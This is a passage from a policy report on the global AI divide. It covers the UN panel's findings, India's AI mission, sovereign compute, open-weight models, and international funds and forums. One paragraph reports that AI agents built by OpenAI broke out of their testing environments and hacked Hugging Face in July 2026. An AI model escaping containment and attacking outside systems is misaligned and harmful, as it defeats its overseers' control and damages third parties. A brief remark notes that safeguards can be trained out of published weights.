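Countries need people who can adapt AI models to local needs and design tools around them, but those people don't have to train a frontier model. The UN panel described an AI assistant in one national health app that was 93% accurate when first assessing patients, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. That is a single comparison, and a local team can sometimes get such results by adapting a model that someone else built. The design around a model can matter as much as its origin. In a 2025 trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but worse when tested later. A tutoring version that gave guided hints raised practice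 scores by 127% and reduced the later harm.

### Influence over how AI develops

The UN panel argued that the divide is about the capacity to influence AI as well as access to it. It divided this capacity into infrastructure, talent, and the ability to govern AI and use it in public services. Private companies made 91% of the notable models of 2025, so their staff decide what goes into the training data, which safeguards to add and when a model is ready for release. A ministry in Dhaka can refuse to buy a model, but it can't change those decisions. Without its own testing facilities and experts, it may not know which changes to ask for.

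Building AI domestically does not guarantee public influence over it either. The panel reported that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI. American voters have no more say than Bangladeshi voters in what training data Anthropic uses, although Americans can vote for a government with power over the company.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, published by the UN AI Advisory Body in 2024, examined which countries had endorsed statements from seven international AI initiatives outside the United Nations. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of the initiatives and seven were party to all. The figure of 118 is often cited as evidence for lack of influence, but in the broader claim that these countries take no part in major discussions of AI governance. An article on eTrade for all, for example, called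 them "absent from major AI governance discussions". The UN panel credited the figure to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, although it originally came from the advisory body.

The count shows that 118 countries had not signed up to any of seven particular initiatives by 2024, not that they were absent from every major discussion. It deliberately left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, where poorer countries do have a voice. It also did not count a country as involved merely because the European Union or the African Union was. The advisory body itself warned more than two years ago that its analysis was "likely to be outdated within months".

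The sample also included the G7's own initiative, so only G7 members could be party to all seven initiatives. That excludes China, the second-largest developer of notable models, but includes Italy, which is not among the leading developers. Membership in these groups follows wealth and alliances more closely than AI research. The count is good evidence that many countries have no part in these initiatives, but it does not show that the R&D divide is the reason.

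Some countries can influence AI without building it. The Netherlands and Taiwan have leverage because they make machines and chips that AI companies need. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents, wherever those providers are based. It can do this because companies don't want to lose hundreds of millions of fairly rich customers. If Malawi imposed the same rule, a supplier might leave.

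The authoritarian capture that the panel warned of is a projection, but the June order is a smaller, real example of how influence works. Lutnick's restrictions applied to citizens of the other six G7 countries as much as to anyone else's. G7 membership did not protect these countries, but it did get them a hearing. Within a week, their leaders were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models, and French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

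## Proposals to narrow the divide and the evidence for them

In January 2025 Bengio's team concluded that attempts to close the AI R&D divide "have not been successful". Most had aimed to widen access to compute, teach AI skills in low- and middle-income countries or release open-weight models. The team also found little evidence on whether any of these remedies work. The divide might have widened faster without them, so its growth doesn't prove that they fail.

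Closing the gap is also a stricter standard than reducing its harms. A country could protect its hospitals from a foreign cutoff of AI services, or make more use of AI, and still be far behind the United States in AI research.

| Remedy | What it supplies | Harm it could reduce | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic compute | Chips under local law | Dependence | Foreign chip makers and often foreign operators |
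| Training | People who can build, adapt and test AI | Unequal benefits | Emigration, if there is little compute at home |
| Open-weight models | Models that no supplier can switch off | Dependence and unequal benefits | Reliance on foreign developers for the next model |
| International funds | Money, chips and expertise | Unequal benefits | Reliance on donors |
| International forums | A hearing | Lack of influence | Companies' control over their own models |

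### Domestic and shared compute

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion). The government signs up companies that supply AI chips and subsidises what Indian start-ups and researchers pay to use them. By August 2026 the programme had more than 38,000 chips, which users could rent for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, according to Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026).

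By then the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million hours of chip time, as ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 chips running together would supply that much in about ten days. If the average Indian chip is as fast as an H100, xAI's data centres in Memphis could supply the same amount of computing in about 17 hours. The Indian chips may be in use the rest of the time, because their owners can serve other customers. In October Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) described plans to sell capacity abroad. But Indian projects have so far received little subsidised computing time by the standards of frontier development.

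The government has also selected 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 large and 8 small, and some of the companies behind them already have models. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) lists a speech model from Gnani, multilingual models from BharatGen and two models from Sarvam with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The largest Chinese models have at least 19 times as many parameters as Sarvam's larger one. The programme has also produced 62 prototypes and 20 applications in use. These totals count products and approvals, so they don't show whether an Indian model understands Bhojpuri better than a foreign one, or whether Sarvam would have built its models without the subsidy.

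Taxpayers may get some of the money back. India's government plans to take a 1% to 2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the company's $1.5 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

Sahdev thinks India should prioritize funding for data in its own languages over compute. Compute takes more than 40% of the mission's budget, yet competition between chip makers lowers the cost of a given level of AI performance without India's help, and chips bought today will be out of date in a few years. Data in India's languages will not be produced unless someone pays for them. In a November 2026 brief, the UN panel similarly judged that data have the highest reuse value and currently attract the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI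 capacity* (2026). Sahdev's argument about price is weaker for researchers who need chips now, because rental prices rose in 2026.

A country's control over AI chips depends on who runs them as well as where they are. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries, found some in 123, and checked news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. For each project they recorded the operator, the company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and the sample includes both planned and existing projects.

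American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for computing power. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies had 5% of the total value, and domestic operators outside the United States and China had 11%. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, worth 36% of the total, so the true American share by value could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. They also began with a list of 26 well-known operators, 22 of them American or Chinese, so local companies were harder to identify and may run many of the remaining projects.

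The nationality of a data centre's operator matters because a government can give orders to its own companies abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that compel companies to hand over data wherever they store it. If an American company runs a data centre in Nairobi that holds Kenyan hospital records, the American and Kenyan governments may both claim authority over the records. Which government prevails depends on the company's cooperation, treaties and how hard each government presses its claim.

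A third test is who makes the chips. India's come from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, all American companies, so a US export ban could stop India from getting new ones. A ban would not switch off chips already installed, which is an advantage over renting computing power from abroad, though it may not last. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists remote enforcement built into the hardware among the possible ways to govern AI, and chips with such a feature could be disabled from abroad.

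Local compute also uses local electricity and water. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) models a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in several countries. With evaporative cooling, the cluster would use 34.3 million litres of water a year in the United Arab Emirates, 22.9 million in India and 13.7 million in Kenya. Immersing the chips in a cooling liquid would cut the Emirati figure to 0.57 million. The cluster would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid, 1,964 on Kenya's and 412 on Sweden's. These are order-of-magnitude estimates based on national averages.

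Even the Emirati cluster would use only about as much water as 940 people need, although Syed and colleagues call the water figures alarming. Scaled up to 38,000 chips, their model gives about 850 million litres a year for India, or 0.6% of what the country's data centres used in 2024. Electricity is a more serious constraint, because 38,000 chips would need nearly 90 megawatts and 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Bangladesh's government could cut the emissions from its computing by 97% by renting machines in Sweden, but it would have to accept Swedish law and the operator's terms.

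### Researchers and the compute they need

Technology companies have paid for AI and digital skills courses across Africa, Latin America and Asia. Bengio's team found no evidence that these courses increase the number of significant AI models from low- and middle-income countries. They were also unsure whether new infrastructure in those countries would attract talent or go unused for lack of experts.

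Skills and compute are each much less useful without the other. A graduate in Kampala who has learned to train language models needs regular time on a cluster to stay good at it. If Uganda has no cluster, the graduate can make the most of the training by emigrating, and several rich countries offer visas to people with exactly those skills. Uganda will then have paid to educate an engineer who works abroad. Similarly, a ministry that buys a thousand chips needs engineers who can split one training job between them and keep it going when some of them fail. Without such engineers, the chips will run only small jobs or sit idle.

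India's AI mission is paying for both chips and training. It has subsidised chips, set up 27 data and AI laboratories and approved 58 centres of excellence. Even if the mission clearly succeeded, it would be a poor guide for Malawi, because India already had many AI researchers. Researchers would learn more by comparing similar countries or universities, some of which got only chips, some only training and some both.

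Some useful skills need little compute. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of its November brief, recommends only measures that cost less than a frontier laboratory. It describes tests, written with native speakers, that a country can use to find out how well a foreign model works in its own languages. A small team in Dakar could write such a test for Wolof, show a supplier where its model fails and help a ministry choose between products. That would give the ministry some of the expertise it needs to ask for changes, even if nobody in Senegal ever trained a large model.

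Governments can share teachers and courses more easily than chips. Fourteen countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Rwanda and Vietnam, have nominated institutions for an international capacity-building network, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The nominations show interest, but they don't show that the network has trained anyone or persuaded trainees to stay in their home countries.

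### Open-weight models

A developer who starts from an open-weight model avoids the cost of training one from scratch, and can train the model further on local data, connect it to local records and run it on local machines. According to Xinhua, the UN panel found that teams can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. Open-weight models are also the most direct protection against losing access, as users of Fable 5 did in June 2026, because once a hospital in Jakarta has downloaded a model, no supplier can take it back.

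A hospital that runs an open-weight model still depends on others for the next one. If the original developer stops publishing weights, the hospital's version will gradually fall behind. The hospital usually can't inspect the training data, and it can only partly correct weaknesses that come from it. A very large model also needs a lot of chips to run, so the weights are of little use to someone who can't afford the hardware.

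Open-weight models can reduce a country's dependence on foreign AI companies but not end it. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe a service announced by the Indian company Sarvam for running open-weight models, several of them Chinese. An Indian bank that uses a Chinese model on Sarvam's machines is safer from a Chinese order to cut it off than one that sends its requests to servers in China. India would still rely on Chinese companies to publish better models, and China's draft export rules could make the largest ones harder to obtain. Some critics also objected that a company with state-subsidised chips should not build a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan make a broader complaint, that the government has picked a few champions without building the industry around them.

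Open weights are attractive because the developer can't cut off users such as hospitals, but they are risky because it can't cut off fraudsters either. A company that offers a model through an API can watch for abuse, block an account or add a filter, as Anthropic did before it restored Fable 5. It can do none of this after publishing the weights, and anyone who has them can try to train the safeguards away. Adapting a model to a language with little training data may also require extra safety testing.

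The risk of criminal misuse depends on the model. A system that reads eye scans or identifies crop disease is of very little use to criminals, but one that can find unknown flaws in banking software would help them a great deal. Publishing that model's weights would give it to every attacker and every defender at once.

### The risk of spreading dangerous capabilities

Some objections apply to the spread of frontier development itself, regardless of who can use the resulting models. If twenty countries could train frontier models instead of two, thieves could steal a dangerous model from more laboratories, and more governments would have to supervise such a laboratory. Sastry and colleagues point out that a concentrated chip supply makes compute easier to monitor and control than data or algorithms. This concentration therefore makes some safety policies easier to enforce, even though it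 disadvantages most countries.

Sastry and colleagues examine options that include redistributing AI development across countries and building a single large project jointly, though they disagree among themselves about which options are desirable. They also warn that control over compute could concentrate power. A joint project could give several countries a say in frontier research without a separate laboratory in each, if they could agree on who controls it.

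Concentrating frontier development in a few companies has not kept it safe. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to the UN panel and the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The incident is a reason to doubt that a few rich companies will always be careful, but not to expect that twenty less experienced ones would do better.

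Most of the remedies above would not create new frontier developers. India's subsidies have paid for models far smaller than the largest Chinese ones, and the UN panel recommends narrow systems and adapted open models for many countries. Where a more dangerous model would be useful, a supplier can provide access without sharing the weights. For example, a bank in Bogotá could use a powerful cybersecurity model to check its own software, subject to identity verification and limits on what the bank may ask.

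This kind of supervised access addresses much of the safety objection, but the supplier can still withdraw it. It could therefore narrow the gap in benefits without reducing dependence. Governments may have to accept that trade-off for the most dangerous models, or bargain for guarantees such as notice before a cutoff. They have much less reason to accept it for models that pose little danger.

### Shared money and a say in the rules

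Few countries can pay for a large computing programme alone. If ten countries each contributed as many chips as India has, they would have 380,000 chips, but probably still less computing power than xAI has in Memphis. They would also have to agree on where to put the chips, whose law applies and whose researchers get access first. Forty-nine African countries have endorsed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to Syed and colleagues, but their endorsement does not show that any money has been paid.

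Singapore and Rwanda wrote an *AI Playbook for Small States* for a forum of 108 countries and presented it at the United Nations in September 2024. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026), the playbook treats coalitions as a way for small states to pool their demand and talent. States that buy together could ask for better prices or a longer notice period than any of them could get alone.

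The main global funding proposal is a Global AI Fund that the United Nations would help run. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026), the media researcher Bradley McNeil discusses the proposal without giving an amount. He argues that the fund could give countries more AI but deepen the dependence it aims to reduce, because dominant technology companies might contribute much of its money, compute, models and training. He notes that even data centres owned by domestic firms may use Nvidia chips, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models.

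McNeil is right that spreading AI and reducing the power of a few companies are different goals, but whether his objection holds depends on what the companies give and on what terms. A start-up in Accra that gets a year of free credits on one company's cloud learns to build everything around that cloud, and has to pay full price or rebuild when the credits run out. Cash would let it choose a supplier. Money for a Twi speech dataset or for university posts would leave something behind even if the donor withdrew.

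There is also a good case for accepting help that creates some dependence. A clinic that refuses a donated screening tool avoids depending on its maker, but its patients get no screening. The UN brief found documented benefits from AI designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture, and a health ministry may reasonably prefer those benefits now to the possibility of a local product in ten years. Yew and colleagues, who compare "sovereign AI" products with the contracts that foreign companies once had for Middle Eastern oil, suggest measuring how much technology passes to the recipient. A fund could apply that test to its donors and publish the results.

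Funding alone would not give recipient countries a say in how companies build AI. The United Nations scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Every member state could take part, whereas the seven earlier initiatives left out 118 countries. The proposed themes included access to high-performance computing, skills and open-source models, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue is meant for discussing cooperation and sharing experience, so a country can raise a complaint there but can't make a company change its model.

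More governments are talking about AI. It came up in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. But the United States opposes turning such talks into common rules. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Without American agreement, a UN decision would have little effect on most frontier developers.

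China has instead founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty creating it on 16 July 2026 (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The founding members include China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

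Membership gives Laos a formal place in an organisation led by China, one of the two countries that build most leading models. It could bring help with training or access to Chinese models, but it could also replace reliance on American companies with reliance on Chinese ones. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the organisation's aims but no budget, voting rules or first decisions. Those details will determine whether Laos can influence what the organisation does or only receive what China offers.
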